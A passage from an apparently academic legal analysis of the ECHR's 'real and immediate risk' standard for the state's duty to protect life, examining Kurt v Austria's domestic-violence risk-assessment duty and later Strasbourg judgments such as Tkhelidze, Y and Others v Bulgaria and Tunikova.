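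| Harm is about to happen | No, at any time | Not yet, but yes as the day approaches |
| Present and continuing | Yes, from the first day | Yes if the source of the danger exists already; no if it will arise later |
| Escalating pattern | No, because nothing is escalating | No, unless the violence is building towards that day |
| Action needed now | Yes, if an effective measure is available | Only when the remaining time is no longer than the measure takes |

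If harm must be about to happen, the operational duty never protects the person facing the undated risk. The chance of death in the coming month is always 2%, so no month looks more urgent than the last, even though death within five years is more likely than not.

The "act now" definition puts the person without a known date first. If arranging a guard takes a week, the authorities can wait more than eleven months before protecting the person with a known date, without increasing the risk. If they wait six months before protecting the other, there is an 11% chance that the death will happen in the meantime. If the known date were tomorrow, both people would need protection at once, but the person with the known date would have the stronger claim because they would face a 20% risk the next day.

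### Whether the number of lives should matter

Now suppose the undated danger threatens ten thousand people, who would all die in the same event. The risk is still 2% a month and about 21.5% over the year, but the expected number of deaths in that year (the probability times the number of people) rises from about 0.2 to about 2,150. The answer under each of the four definitions stays the same, because none of them depends on how many people would die.

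Specialists in risk analysis would find this strange because, as Bouhon explains, they commonly calculate the level of a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. He finds that the Court gives some weight to both factors but does not combine them systematically. Combining them makes sense because a government that can deal with only one of two equally likely dangers should normally choose the one that threatens more people.

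However, if expected deaths determined what is immediate, any sufficiently terrible scenario could qualify on very thin evidence. A one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people has an expected toll of ten deaths, fifty times that of a 20% risk to one person. Officials would also have to rely on estimates of tiny probabilities, which are the hardest to check.

The number of lives at risk fits better at the next stage, when the authorities decide what to do. In *Officer L*, Lord Carswell kept the threshold constant but let the precautions depend on the circumstances, how difficult the precautions were to take and the available resources. In paragraph 183 of *Kurt*, the Grand Chamber likewise said that the nature and severity of a risk always matter to whether protective measures are proportionate. So a danger to ten thousand people can justify much more expensive or intrusive measures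 than a danger to one. The weakness is that a danger that never counts as immediate does not reach this stage, which leaves the state with only its framework duty.

### What the immediacy condition is for

One way to choose between the definitions is to ask what the condition is meant to achieve. It may help the authorities set priorities, ensure that courts blame them only for what they could foresee, or limit interference with other people's rights.

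Nearness in time is an unreliable guide for setting priorities, as the two risks in the table show. "Present and continuing" is not much better, because it does not rank dangers. Briggs would leave priorities to the later question of whether the authorities acted reasonably. Discussing the requirement of an identified victim, he argues that the duty obliges the authorities only to make a reasonable attempt to help, so extending it to more people would not be an intolerable burden. The same argument could be made about immediacy. But a police force that knows of thousands of threatened people needs to decide whom to help first, and courts usually rule on reasonableness after somebody has died.

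A broad definition of "immediate" does not bring every deadly risk within the operational duty, because other conditions also limit the burden. In *Rabone*, Lord Dyson said that a patient undergoing major surgery may face a real and immediate risk of death without the hospital owing her that duty. He also considered whether the state had assumed responsibility for the person, how vulnerable she was, and whether the risk was of an exceptional kind.

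It is fair to blame officials for failing to prevent a harm only if they had good evidence of the risk. This is a better argument for requiring the harm to be close, since warning signs are often clearest just before an attack, but good evidence can also come from other sources. Bouhon distinguishes between not knowing what a situation may lead to and knowing that it may lead to harm without knowing whether it will. He suggests that the Court expects states to act in the second case, which includes officials who have good evidence of a 2% monthly risk. They do not know when the harm will come, but they know enough for a court to blame them fairly if they do nothing.

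Briggs agrees that knowledge is the bigger obstacle for claimants. In his view, courts interpret "immediate" generously but are reluctant to find that the authorities should have known of the danger. The outcome of *Kurt* broadly supports him, but paragraphs 175 and 176 of the judgment contradict his claims that the Grand Chamber abandoned the idea of a more relaxed test for domestic violence and treated background research as legally irrelevant.

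One of Stoyanova's reasons for keeping the immediacy condition is that it limits state interference. The person the state restricts may be the same person whose life is at risk. Medical Protection's *The Rabone case* reports fears that hospitals will detain depressed patients for longer, or refuse them leave, even when suicide is unlikely.

Stoyanova defends the immediacy condition against Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, who wanted to replace "immediate risk" with "present risk" in two areas. One was domestic violence, where he would have protected members of a group, such as women, who face repeated violence. The other was systemic failures that the authorities know or ought to know about, for example in a hospital service. Stoyanova replies that systemic failures can fall under the framework duty, which does not require immediacy, so there is no need to loosen the operational duty for them.

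That answer suits a badly run hospital service, where the remedy is better regulation, but it works less well when the authorities know of a specific source of danger and could remove it. Stoyanova acknowledges that claimants relying on the framework duty must connect a general failing to the harm they suffered, which can be difficult. Protecting people from an undated danger also doesn't always mean restricting anyone's liberty. At the tip in *Öneryıldız*, for example, the danger came from accumulating gas rather than from a person. Where protection requires coercion, the strict rules on detention in *Kurt* still apply.

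### A combined definition

The starting point in a British court is *Rabone*'s phrase "present and continuing", and in Strasbourg *Kurt* provides the starting point for domestic violence cases. For dangers that neither court has considered, combining the definitions is more useful. A risk to life is then immediate when its source exists now, the evidence shows a substantial chance of death within a stated period, and waiting would appreciably reduce the chance of preventing it.

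This definition is a proposal, not the Court's test, and its last element depends on the inference from Judge Koskelo's opinion. It covers the main cases in which courts have found an immediate risk. Melanie Rabone's doctor could easily have refused her leave on 19 April, but once she had gone home the hospital could do much less to protect her. In *Olewnik-Cieplińska*, every extra day of captivity gave the kidnappers another chance to kill their victim. Unlike "present and continuing", the definition also requires the claimant to identify a useful measure and show why it could not wait.

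Without a rule for choosing the period, each side will pick the one that suits it. A sensible period runs from the decision until the authorities could next reconsider and put protection in place. In *Rabone* that was roughly the two days of leave. If officials can review an undated danger every month and stop it within a week, the period is about five weeks, and a monthly risk of 2% becomes a risk of between 2% and 3%. If the only effective measure takes two years to build, the period is at least two years, and the same monthly risk adds up to about 38% over two years.

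## Carrying out the risk assessment the Court requires

In *Kurt*, the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities dealing with domestic violence must assess the risk themselves, "in order to be in a position to know" whether someone's life is in real and immediate danger. They must carry out a lethality risk assessment, considering whether the abuser may kill someone as well as whether he will be violent again.

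In paragraph 168, the Court required this assessment to be "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive". It explained that the first two words require the authorities to form their own view of the danger instead of relying solely on the victim's, and to ask for the information they need instead of waiting for her to volunteer it. A comprehensive assessment covers all the relevant risk factors and everyone who may be in danger.

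### The steps and what they guard against

The Court first requires the authorities to respond immediately to any allegation of domestic violence (paragraph 165). In earlier cases it had found that delay made a complaint useless and let the abuser act with impunity, which encouraged more violence. Ms Kurt accepted that the Austrian police had not been slow. The prosecutor received the police's written report about ten hours after she went to them.

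The victim's own view of the risk is the starting point, but the authorities must then look beyond it, because fear or dependence may lead her to play down the violence, withdraw a complaint or return to the abuser. In *Talpis*, the Court did not treat such behaviour as decisive evidence that the danger was low.

Officers must also ask relevant questions and obtain information from other state agencies, since the victim may not know the most important facts. PILA's *ECHR* (2025), a news item from an Irish public interest law group, describes such a case, *N.D. v Switzerland*, in which a man abducted his former partner, held her for eleven hours and raped her. Several Swiss authorities had known about his criminal record, but she had not. The ECHR Blog (2025) explains that the Court considered the authorities' knowledge as a whole, although no single office may have had enough information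 to recognise the danger. A police force therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it did not know what was in another agency's file.

Next, the authorities should consider risk factors that research has linked to serious violence. This makes them less likely to trust a favourable impression of the suspect. The Court called the judgment of well-trained officers essential and said that standardised checklists can help to make an assessment comprehensive. GREVIO, the Istanbul Convention's monitoring body, gave the Court a list of eleven common warning signs:

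- the victim has left or filed for separation
- earlier violence
- the abuser's psychological problems
- an earlier restrictive order against him
- addiction
- unemployment
- threats to take the children away
- sexual violence
- threats to kill the victim and her children
- threats of suicide
- coercive and controlling behaviour

GREVIO gave particular importance to a further sign, access to a firearm. By the evening of 22 May 2012, the Austrian police had heard evidence of ten of the eleven signs, and possibly of the eleventh, unemployment. This count suggests that a standard list would have drawn attention to facts that the police form left out, such as E.'s gambling and his threat to hang himself. It does not measure probability, because the signs overlap and do not carry equal weight.

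Checklists are not compulsory, and the dissenters agreed. Judge Koskelo warned in her concurring opinion that a standard form may miss something specific to the case, and that filling it in can become a bureaucratic routine that shows no real thought about the danger.

The authorities must also identify every potential victim and consider that each may face a different level of risk. This guards against concentrating only on the person who made the complaint. It matters especially for children because, as the Court recognised in paragraph 163, an abuser may kill them as the "ultimate form of punishment" for his partner.

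The last steps, in paragraph 174, are to keep a basic record of the assessment and share the result. The record shows that somebody carried out the assessment and gives other officials something to act on. The police should tell the victim the outcome and share information about the risk with people who see her or her children regularly, including teachers. The teacher who let E. take his son out of class did not have this information. GREVIO also wanted the authorities to keep reassessing the risk throughout the proceedings, since victims may otherwise feel safe because of an outdated assessment.

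### The two-part review

In paragraph 159, the Court said that to decide whether a state has met its operational duty, it must examine whether the authorities assessed the risk adequately. If they found a risk that triggered the duty to act, or should have found one, the Court must also examine whether their protective measures were adequate.

The words "or ought to have been identified" prevent a state from lowering its obligations by underestimating the danger. If the police wrongly classify a deadly threat as minor and only warn the suspect, the Court will ask whether a warning was an adequate response to a deadly threat.

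A careful risk assessment by one agency does not protect the state if other authorities fail to act on it. In *Landi v Italy* (2022), a man tried to kill his partner and killed their son. According to a summary by Lexploria, the carabinieri, one of Italy's police forces, had assessed the risk autonomously, proactively and exhaustively each time he attacked the family. But according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release, *Judgment Landi v. Italy* (2022), the national authorities as a whole failed to assess the risk of more violence promptly and proactively, and failed to take measures to reduce it.

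### How the majority and the dissenters judged the police

The majority in *Kurt* found that the assessment of the danger to Ms Kurt met all three requirements, even though the police had not used a standardised procedure. The seven dissenters thought the police had followed a poor procedure and given the evidence the wrong weight.

| Issue | Majority | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms | The police found no gun registered to E., and it did not seem likely that he would get one. | The police should have asked Ms Kurt about weapons, because the register covers only lawful ones. |
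| The children | Nobody explicitly assessed their risk separately, but doing so would not have changed the situation. | The police concentrated on the mother. They should at least have treated the violence against her as a risk to the children. |
| E.'s calm manner | It could be misleading and should not be decisive, but the weight given to it did not undermine the conclusion. | The authorities relied on it too much. A man who is calm with the police may still attack his family. |
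| The strangulation | The police did not overlook it, because their report to the prosecutor mentioned it. | The authorities missed or underplayed an important warning sign of homicide. |
| The threats to kill the children | E. was targeting his wife, and the authorities did not consider the threats serious or credible enough to show a risk to life. | E. had explicitly threatened to kill the children, and a violent father facing separation may do so to punish their mother. |

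The majority checked whether the police had recorded the strangulation, while the dissenters asked whether anyone had understood what it implied. A risk assessment can be poor even when the file contains every relevant fact, if nobody considers what the facts mean together.

The majority's reasoning is weakest on the threats. E. may well have threatened the children to frighten his wife, but that motive does not change who would die if he carried out the threat. The majority's treatment of the threats is also hard to reconcile with its own statement in paragraph 163 about abusers who kill children to punish a partner.

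The police and prosecution records also support the dissenters. The police form for the barring order listed escalating violence, the separation and E.'s tendency to trivialise violence as signs of increased danger, but the police did not send it to the prosecutor. The prosecutor decided during a telephone call to leave E. at liberty. His note of the call mentions daily threats to kill Ms Kurt but not the threats to kill the children, which appeared in the written report that the police emailed at 11.20 that night. The dissenters added that a 2010 ministry decree did not authorise the police to assess risk beyond what a barring order required, which was only a danger of further violence. They found no record that anyone had assessed the risk of a killing, although the police had further opportunities to do so after interviewing the children and when E. returned to the station on 24 May.

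Judge Elósegui, who also wrote a separate dissent, raised the more basic problem that the police had interviewed Ms Kurt in German without an interpreter, although her counsellor spoke Turkish with her because her German was not very good. Officers who must actively seek information need to be sure that the victim can give it. But Ms Kurt's lawyers had not mentioned the language problem before the Grand Chamber hearing, so it could hardly have carried much weight in the judgment.

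The majority had better support for its view that the danger to the children was hard to see. Ms Kurt had an experienced counsellor with her, and neither of them asked for a complete ban on contact between E. and the children. The Austrian government told the Court that an expert from the counselling centre had used a standardised assessment and reached the same result as the authorities. If so, the boy might not have been saved even if the authorities had used a standardised tool.

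The dissenters also rejected the majority's point that nothing had suggested danger at the school. They argued that violence depends on the person, not the place, so a man barred by the police from his home may attack somewhere else. The dissenters have the better argument. E.'s earlier violence had taken place at home because he lived there with his victims, which the barring order no longer allowed.

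In its commentary, the Oxford Human Rights Hub sees "little doubt" that a better assessment and a warning to the school would have prevented the murder. The dissenters were more careful, and considered it somewhat speculative to say exactly which measures would have been enough, because nobody had properly assessed the threat. They relied on the Court's usual test of whether measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome.

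### What the homicide studies can prove

The dissenters relied on two American studies to explain why the police should have taken the strangulation and the possibility of a gun more seriously. Citing a 2008 article by Nancy Glass and colleagues, they said that in some jurisdictions the risk of homicide is seven times higher for people whose partners have strangled them. They also reported that 43 per cent of women murdered in domestic assaults had been strangled by their partner in the previous year. They cited a 2003 study by Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues to show that a gun's presence increases a female victim's risk of homicide by 500 per cent.

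These are relative risks, so they do not measure how likely a killing is. If one in 10,000 women in a group would otherwise be killed by a partner in a given year, a sevenfold increase brings the figure to seven in 10,000, leaving 9,993 who would not be killed. The 43 per cent figure is the share of killed women who had previously been strangled, so it does not mean that 43 per cent of strangled women will be killed. It suggests that officers who look for strangulation would find this warning sign in many cases that end in murder, and in many more that do not.

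The studies also concern the killing of women, whereas the Court had to decide about a child. They are good evidence that E. was dangerous to his wife, and the dissenters argued that his general dangerousness was relevant to the children as well. That inference is reasonable, especially given his threats, but the figures do not measure the danger to a son. The gun study is further limited because the police had no evidence that E. had a gun, though it shows why they should have asked whether he did.

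So the research supports a duty to investigate more strongly than it supports a finding that the boy's life was at immediate risk. A sign that multiplies a small risk by seven is a good reason to spend another hour asking questions, even if the risk is still too small to justify drastic measures.

### What triggers the duty to assess

The duty to assess has to begin before the authorities know of a real and immediate risk, since otherwise they would have to know the result of the assessment before they were obliged to carry it out. In paragraph 159, the Court said only that assessment is part of the operational duty "where the presence of a risk so requires", which does not settle when the duty to assess begins.

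The Court was clearer about domestic violence, where authorities must respond immediately to "allegations". It considered relevant GREVIO's view that they should assess the risk as soon as they receive a complaint. It did not require the victim to allege a threat to her life or to prove the violence first. Ms Kurt's report to the police on 22 May 2012 triggered the duty to respond in her case.

Each new complaint calls for another assessment. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Y and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), a woman complained several times over nine months before her husband murdered her. The Court criticised the authorities for not assessing the risk each time. According to a summary by Lexploria, prosecutors in the same office dealt with two incidents only days apart, apparently without coordinating or considering whether the quick succession of threats meant she was in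 danger. Authorities can miss an escalation if they consider each complaint in isolation.

The duty to assess risk may arise without a formal complaint. In *Tunikova and Others v Russia* (2021), according to another summary by Lexploria, the Court found that the authorities had to assess the risk of further violence because they had been aware, "or ought to have been aware", of the violence the applicants had already suffered. In domestic violence cases, the duty is therefore best understood as arising when the authorities know or ought to know of violence, usually from a complaint. Such knowledge is much easier to establish than knowledge of a real and immediate risk to life.

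It is uncertain what triggers the duty to assess risk outside domestic violence. The need to assess risk is one of the general principles in *Kurt*, and Stoyanova notes that the Court has since cited it in a case about a child who died after schoolmates beat him. But she found no judgment from between June 2021 and early November 2022 that applied it as a separate duty to non-deadly violence outside the home. She cautions against extending it to every kind of harm, because that could push states into excessive precaution and societies may have to accept some risks. Anyone who wants to apply the duty to another danger, such as an AI system, must therefore identify a warning that can trigger it in place of a domestic violence complaint.

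### A bad assessment that makes no difference

The outcome of *Kurt* suggests that a poor assessment does not by itself breach Article 2 if a good one would have found no real and immediate risk, although the two-part review could be read otherwise. In paragraph 205, the majority accepted that nobody had explicitly assessed the children's risk separately, but held that on the information then available doing so "would not have changed the situation". In paragraph 211, it nevertheless described the assessment as autonomous, proactive and comprehensive, and concluded that Austria had no duty to take further measures because the assessment had not revealed a deadly risk to the boy.

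That description is hard to reconcile with paragraph 173, which requires any assessment to be able to identify and address all the potential victims systematically. The most plausible explanation is that the majority considered the omission harmless.

Judge Koskelo's requirement that a failure be causally relevant to the risk supports this approach. If a proper assessment would have found no risk, failing to carry one out did not deprive anyone of protection.

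None of the seventeen judges found a breach of Article 2 merely because the police had assessed the risk badly. Even the dissenters left open whether a seriously flawed assessment could still lead to adequate protection in some cases, and went on to examine the measures taken. They found a violation because the risk to the children had been discernible and the barring order was not enough.

Stoyanova explains the inconsistency by noting that the Court frames the duty more concretely at some stages of its reasoning than at others. At the most general level, the state must take appropriate steps to protect life, which includes assessing risks. In the context of domestic violence, the Court is more concrete and seems to make risk assessment a separate duty. It gives risk assessment its own heading, relies on a treaty provision that requires an assessment whatever the result, and says that the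 authorities "are under a duty" to carry one out. But when the Court applies the duty to the children in *Kurt*, it treats the likely result of the assessment as decisive.

She argues that the outcome depends on what the Court thinks the assessment is for. Austria failed as soon as it left out the children if the assessment is meant to enable the authorities to learn of a danger. But if it is meant to establish knowledge of a deadly risk, the omission did not matter, because the majority thought there was no such risk. She also sees an institutional reason for the Court's hesitation. The more precisely it tells states what to do, the more it acts as a rule-maker, although states are supposed to be free to choose how they protect people.

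Cases about ill-treatment go further. In *Case of Tunikova and Others v. Russia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights said it did not matter that one applicant had suffered no further violence, because the authorities still had to show that they had assessed the risk. The Court's *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025) describes *Scuderoni v Italy*, in which a domestic court refused a woman a protection order without any risk assessment. The Court found that this violated the prohibition of ill-treatment and her right to respect for private life. But these applicants had already suffered the kind of harm that the prohibition covers, and neither case required the Court to find a risk to life. The two cases therefore do not overturn the approach in *Kurt* for claims under Article 2.

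### What the authorities should have known

Under that approach, a claim may depend on what a proper assessment would have revealed. Stoyanova distinguishes three ways of deciding what authorities "ought to have known". A court could ask what was objectively or scientifically foreseeable, what the authorities would have learnt if they had done their duty, or what they should have concluded from the information they already had. The last test is the easiest for the state to satisfy. It can also give officials a reason not to investigate, because evidence they never collected cannot count against them.

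Ms Kurt told the Court that the police never asked her about weapons, and that if they had, she would have said E. had often told her he could get a gun with a single call. If the Court counts what the police would have learnt by asking, they ought to have known this. But in paragraph 207 the majority relied on "the information available to them" when it decided that E. had not seemed likely to get a gun. That test is narrower than its own principle in paragraph 169, which requires officers to ask relevant questions.

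The dissenters wanted a stricter rule, under which a state could deny that it knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk only if it had carried out a comprehensive assessment. A state could then not benefit from failing to look for a risk. A poor assessment would not by itself prove that a life was at risk, and the dissenters still pointed to evidence that was, "or should have been", available to the police. The majority did not adopt the rule in those terms, although paragraph 168 moves towards it by making assessment the way authorities learn of a risk.

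*Y and Others* makes it somewhat easier for applicants to prove what a proper assessment would have found. In a passage reproduced in Police Human Rights Resources' *Y and Others v. Bulgaria (Application no. 9077/18)*, the Court said that the authorities would "likely" have realised that the husband "could pose" a real and immediate risk. The applicants did not have to show that a proper assessment would certainly have reached that conclusion. But the Court was again relying on information the authorities already had, including an allegation that the husband had access to a handgun.

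After *N.D. v Switzerland*, that information also includes what different agencies know between them. The European Court of Human Rights' case-law guide, *Domestic violence*, lists failings in that case that include the lack of an adequate assessment, poor coordination, and the absence of measures that would have had a real chance of changing the outcome. After these judgments, a state will struggle to deny that it knew of a danger its own files reveal. Its position is less clear when no agency had the relevant fact on file and an official would have learnt it only by asking.

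## How later judgments have applied immediacy

Since *Kurt*, the European Court of Human Rights has usually found immediacy easy to establish in domestic violence cases. Its Chambers have inferred an immediate risk from long-running abuse, or from threats and a breached protection order, without asking how soon an attack was likely. In other cases, the Court has adopted the duty to assess risk, but there is little evidence that it has adopted the flexible reading of "immediate".

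### Lasting abuse in two Georgian cases

Judges at the European Court of Human Rights finished deliberating in *Tkhelidze v. Georgia* on 16 June 2021, the day after the Grand Chamber delivered *Kurt*. According to the judgment, M.T., a university teacher, lived with L.M., who was pathologically jealous. In September 2014 he beat her, and she moved to her mother's flat. He then sent her death threats and tried to smash down the door. Her mother told the police that he had taken a hand grenade to M.T.'s workplace. Between 29 April and 16 October, the two women asked the police for help at least eleven times.

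Officers told M.T. that they could not arrest a man merely for making threats. Her mother said that one of them suggested that her brothers break his bones instead. Georgian law allowed an officer at the scene to issue a restraining order, but none did. On 17 October L.M. called M.T. out of a class she was teaching, shot her dead and killed himself.

The Court considered the reality and the immediacy of the danger separately. It found the danger real because L.M. had admitted making death threats, drank heavily and had a criminal record, and because M.T. was so frightened that she carried pepper spray and a taser. On immediacy, it relied only on the violence being "a lasting situation" rather than a series of separate episodes, and held that in such a situation "there can hardly be any doubt about the immediacy of the danger".

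The reasoning in *Tkhelidze* goes further than *Kurt*, where the Grand Chamber relied on the tendency of domestic violence to escalate. It requires neither escalation nor an estimate of when the attack will come, so it is close to the British phrase "present and continuing". The Court cited *Opuz*, *Talpis* and a 2009 Croatian case for this point, not paragraphs 175 and 176 of *Kurt*. It did cite *Kurt* on the lethality risk assessment, which the Georgian police had not carried out. One of the seven judges, Lətif Hüseynov, had argued in 2019 that abuse is often continuous and had doubted whether immediacy should be a condition at all.

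A defensible reading of the sentence about lasting situations is that once the evidence shows a danger to someone's life, the lasting nature of the abuse is enough to make that danger immediate. The sentence cannot mean that all continuing domestic violence puts a life at immediate risk, because the Grand Chamber found no immediate risk to the life of E.'s son even though E. had beaten Ms Kurt for years and slapped their children. The Court in *Tkhelidze* also concluded that there was an immediate threat to M.T.'s "safety", which is a wider term than "life".

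Seven months later another Chamber repeated the reasoning in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A and B v. Georgia* (2022). The abuser, D, was a police officer. After he beat his former partner, C, in August 2013, three of his colleagues questioned her in front of him, and one told her that wife-beating was commonplace. Prosecutors accepted D's written promise to stop. On 5 July 2014 C complained to the ministry's inspectorate about two more assaults, and fifteen days later D was promoted. The inspectorate interviewed her on 25 July, and shortly after she left, D shot her five times with his service pistol.

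The Court held that this was clearly a lasting situation of domestic violence, so there could be "no doubt" about the immediacy of the danger. In *Osman*, the family lost because it could not identify a decisive stage at which the police should have recognised the threat. The Court did not look for such a stage in either Georgian case. This matters in *A and B* because C made no recorded complaint for ten months before July 2014. It would be hard to say whether the risk was immediate during those months if an attack had to be close, but the gap makes no difference if lasting abuse is enough. However, the Georgian government did not contest the applicants' legal arguments, so nobody argued the point before the Court.

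### Threats without physical violence

*Y and Others v Bulgaria* is more closely tied to *Kurt*, because the Chamber cited paragraphs 175 and 176 of *Kurt* when it found the risk immediate. It is also a harder case than the Georgian ones. The European Court of Human Rights recounted that Mrs V. had never reported a physical attack by her estranged husband. In November 2016 she told the police that he had threatened to shoot her, that he owned a handgun and that she suspected him of slashing her tyres. In February 2017 he chased her through Sofia. A court ordered him to stay a hundred metres from her, but it described the violence as purely psychological and fined him the equivalent of €102.

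On 17 August her husband followed her car, wearing a baseball cap and dark glasses. She called the emergency number, but the call handler thought there was no point in sending a patrol because he had gone. Just before 7 p.m. she made a written complaint, asking the police to act before he did "something fatal". The next morning the police gave an inspector twenty days to report back. She complained to prosecutors just before noon, and shortly before 3 p.m. her husband shot her dead outside a café.

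The Bulgarian government argued that the man had no history of violence and that police in a big city could not have reacted within a few hours. The Court held that the authorities ought to have known of a real and immediate risk "at the latest" on 17 August. A risk can therefore be immediate even if the victim has not yet suffered physical violence. In this case, threats, obsessive behaviour, a reported handgun and the breach of a protection order were together enough.

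The words "at the latest" leave open whether the risk was immediate before that day. The Court suggested that the police could have tried to seize the handgun as early as November 2016, nine months before the killing. If the operational duty required them to do so, the risk must already have been immediate then. But the Court mentioned seizing the handgun only as one of several steps that might have followed from a proper assessment, and it expressly declined to say which steps the authorities should have taken.

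### An attack not yet planned

The longest known interval between a last warning and an attack in these domestic violence judgments is twelve days, in *Tunikova and Others v Russia*. The four women in that case relied on the prohibition of ill-treatment in Article 3. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the husband of one of them, Ms Gracheva, drove her into the woods on 10 November 2017, held a knife to her throat and threatened to dissolve her body in acid. Her mother reported it the next day. On 29 November a police inspector took a further statement from Ms Gracheva and, by her account, called her husband's conduct a "manifestation of love". Twelve days later, on 11 December, he drove her back into the woods and cut off both her hands with an axe.

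He later testified that he had formed this plan on about 1 December. If so, he was not yet planning the attack when Ms Gracheva last spoke to the police, and the risk of it was not "immediate" in the ordinary sense. The Court nevertheless held that the authorities should already have assessed the risk of more violence and taken steps to protect her. It suggested that they could have offered her somewhere else to live.

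*Tunikova* is weaker authority on immediacy than these facts suggest. The Court based the duty on the authorities' knowledge of past violence and made no separate finding that the risk to Ms Gracheva was immediate. Its summary of *Kurt* also put the duty to respond "immediately" and the "immediacy" of the risk under one heading, although the Grand Chamber had discussed them separately. The judgment does show that the Court will take account of the cycles described in paragraph 175 when the danger is ill-treatment rather than death.

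### The most recent cases, and two claims that failed

Several later judgments found that states had failed to protect people from domestic violence, but they add more on risk assessment than on immediacy. In *Landi v Italy* (*Affaire Landi c. Italie*, 2022), where a father had killed his son in 2018, the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 2. It rejected the mother's discrimination claim because there was no systemic failing and Italy had introduced new measures since *Talpis*. A state can therefore improve its general protection and still breach the operational duty in a particular case.

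In *Case of Gaidukevich v. Georgia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Georgia had failed to protect a woman from domestic violence that ended in her death. OC Media's *European court rules against Georgia in femicide case* reports that she had contacted the police at least sixteen times. The Georgian authorities treated her death as suicide, and the Court criticised them for not examining whether it was murder.

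*N.D. v Switzerland* (2025) is the latest of these findings of an Article 2 breach. The abduction took place in 2007, after the applicant had ended the relationship, according to PILA. Two newer judgments against Italy concern ill-treatment and private life. In *Scuderoni* (2025), a civil court set the hearing for nine months after the woman asked for protection, according to the European Court of Human Rights. PILA's *ECtHR Finds Italy Failed to Protect Mother and Children in Domestic Violence* (2026) describes an ultimately unsuccessful request in the criminal case that dismissed a knife held to the mother's throat as a "bad joke". Neither case required the Court to decide whether a life was at immediate risk.

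Two claims about violence outside the home failed. The European Court of Human Rights' Article 2 guide lists both among cases in which it was not established that the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk. *Derenik Mkrtchyan and Gayane Mkrtchyan v Armenia* (2021) concerned a ten-year-old with existing health problems who died during a fight with classmates while the teacher was out of the room. *Tagiyeva v Azerbaijan* (2022) concerned a well-known writer stabbed to death by an unknown attacker several years after a fatwa against him in Iran.

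The threat in *Tagiyeva* resembles the undated one that Leslie Green reported in *Osman*. An old, open-ended threat was not enough to trigger the operational duty. But the claim may have failed because of what the authorities knew rather than because the danger had no date, so the case does not establish that an undated threat can never be immediate.

| Case | Warnings | Time from last warning to attack | Assessment or response | Was the risk immediate? |
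|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kurt* (2021) | Reports of beatings, rape and threats to kill the children | 3 days | Police assessed the danger to the mother, but not separately to the children | No, as regards the son |
| *Tkhelidze* (2021) | At least 11 requests for help in six months | 1 day | No lethality assessment or restraining order | Yes, because the abuse was lasting |
| *Mkrtchyan* (2021) | No known warning of a deadly risk | Not applicable | No operational duty arose | No known real and immediate risk |
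| *Tunikova*, Ms Gracheva (2021, Article 3) | Reports of assault, abduction and a knife threat | 12 days | No assessment; advice to limit contact | No separate finding, but a breach |
| *A and B* (2022) | Complaints in 2012, 2013 and 2014 | Same day | No proper analysis of what might trigger violence | Yes, because the abuse was lasting |
| *Y and Others* (2022) | Death threats, a chase and a breached protection order | About 3 hours | No adequate assessment; police did not enforce the order | Yes, by the previous day at the latest |
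| *Landi* (2022) | Earlier attacks on the family | Attack in 2018 | No prompt, proactive assessment by the authorities as a whole | Implied by the breach |
| *Tagiyeva* (2022) | A fatwa | Several years | No operational duty arose | No known real and immediate risk |
| *Gaidukevich* (2023) | At least 16 contacts with police | Contacts spread over several years | A restraining order, but inadequate protection | Implied by the breach |
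| *N.D.* (2025) | Several authorities knew of the man's past | Attack in 2007, after the relationship ended | Inadequate assessment and poor coordination | Implied by the breach |

Where the timing is known, every successful applicant or victim had contacted the authorities in the twelve days before the attack, and most had done so within a day of it. But Ms Kurt lost even though E. shot her son three days after her report. The more important difference was the evidence about the particular victim. M.T., C and Mrs V. had each told the authorities that the man was threatening to kill them, whereas the majority in *Kurt* thought that E.'s threats to kill his children were really aimed at his wife.

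The state's conduct also differed. The Austrian authorities had questioned E. and barred him from the family's home within hours. In the cases the applicants won, the authorities had done little or had failed to follow up the measures they took. Courts are supposed to decide whether a risk was immediate before they judge the response to it, but they can more easily find that officials should have seen a danger when those officials never tried to assess it.

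The short intervals may reflect which cases reach Strasbourg more than what "immediate" means. People usually bring these claims after an attack, and attacks often come while violence is escalating and the victim is repeatedly asking for help. Someone who has lived under a threat for ten years without being attacked is much less likely to sue. A court could accept that a risk was immediate a year before the harm, but none of the successful cases with known dates required it to do so.

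### What the Court has carried into other settings

Later judgments have applied *Kurt*'s duty to assess risk more widely than any other part of the judgment. The European Court of Human Rights includes this duty in its guide, among the general principles on protecting people from violence by others, along with the two-part review of the risk assessment and the protective measures. It also cites *Kurt* there for the warning against hindsight. Those principles do not include the flexible reading of "immediate". *Mkrtchyan* fits this pattern because the Court cited the need to assess risk, as Stoyanova notes.

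Garahan's *Recognising the Imminence of Suicide Risk* (2025) notes that the Court continued to stress the unpredictability of human conduct in two judgments on suicide in the armed forces, *Nana Muradyan v Armenia* (2022) and *Varyan v Armenia* (2024). As in *Osman*, the Court gave this as a reason not to place an excessive burden on the authorities. Garahan describes domestic violence as the only explicit exception to the strict approach to immediacy.

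In some settings the European Court of Human Rights can protect people without relaxing the immediacy condition. The Court's guide explains that authorities must take certain basic precautions for everyone in detention, to minimise "any potential risk". The Court applied this principle in *Ainis and Others v Italy* (2023), after a man died of a drug overdose in police custody. Authorities must take these precautions even if they do not know that a particular detainee is in immediate danger. The special duty of diligence over firearms, which the Court applied to the Finnish school shooting in *Kotilainen*, also applies without knowledge of an immediate danger to a particular person. The guide links that case to *Svrtan v Croatia* (2024), in which the killer allegedly had a history of violence and illegal gun possession.

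These duties make it less urgent to extend *Kurt*, but they do not cover everything. For example, basic precautions may keep drugs or a belt out of a cell without requiring anyone to consider whether the prisoner should be there.

### Garahan's proposal on suicide

Garahan wants the Court to ask that question. She argues that in prison suicide cases the Court looks for a decisive moment when staff should have known an attempt was coming, and considers only what they did after the person entered custody. As a result, she says, it gives too little weight to a long history of mental illness.

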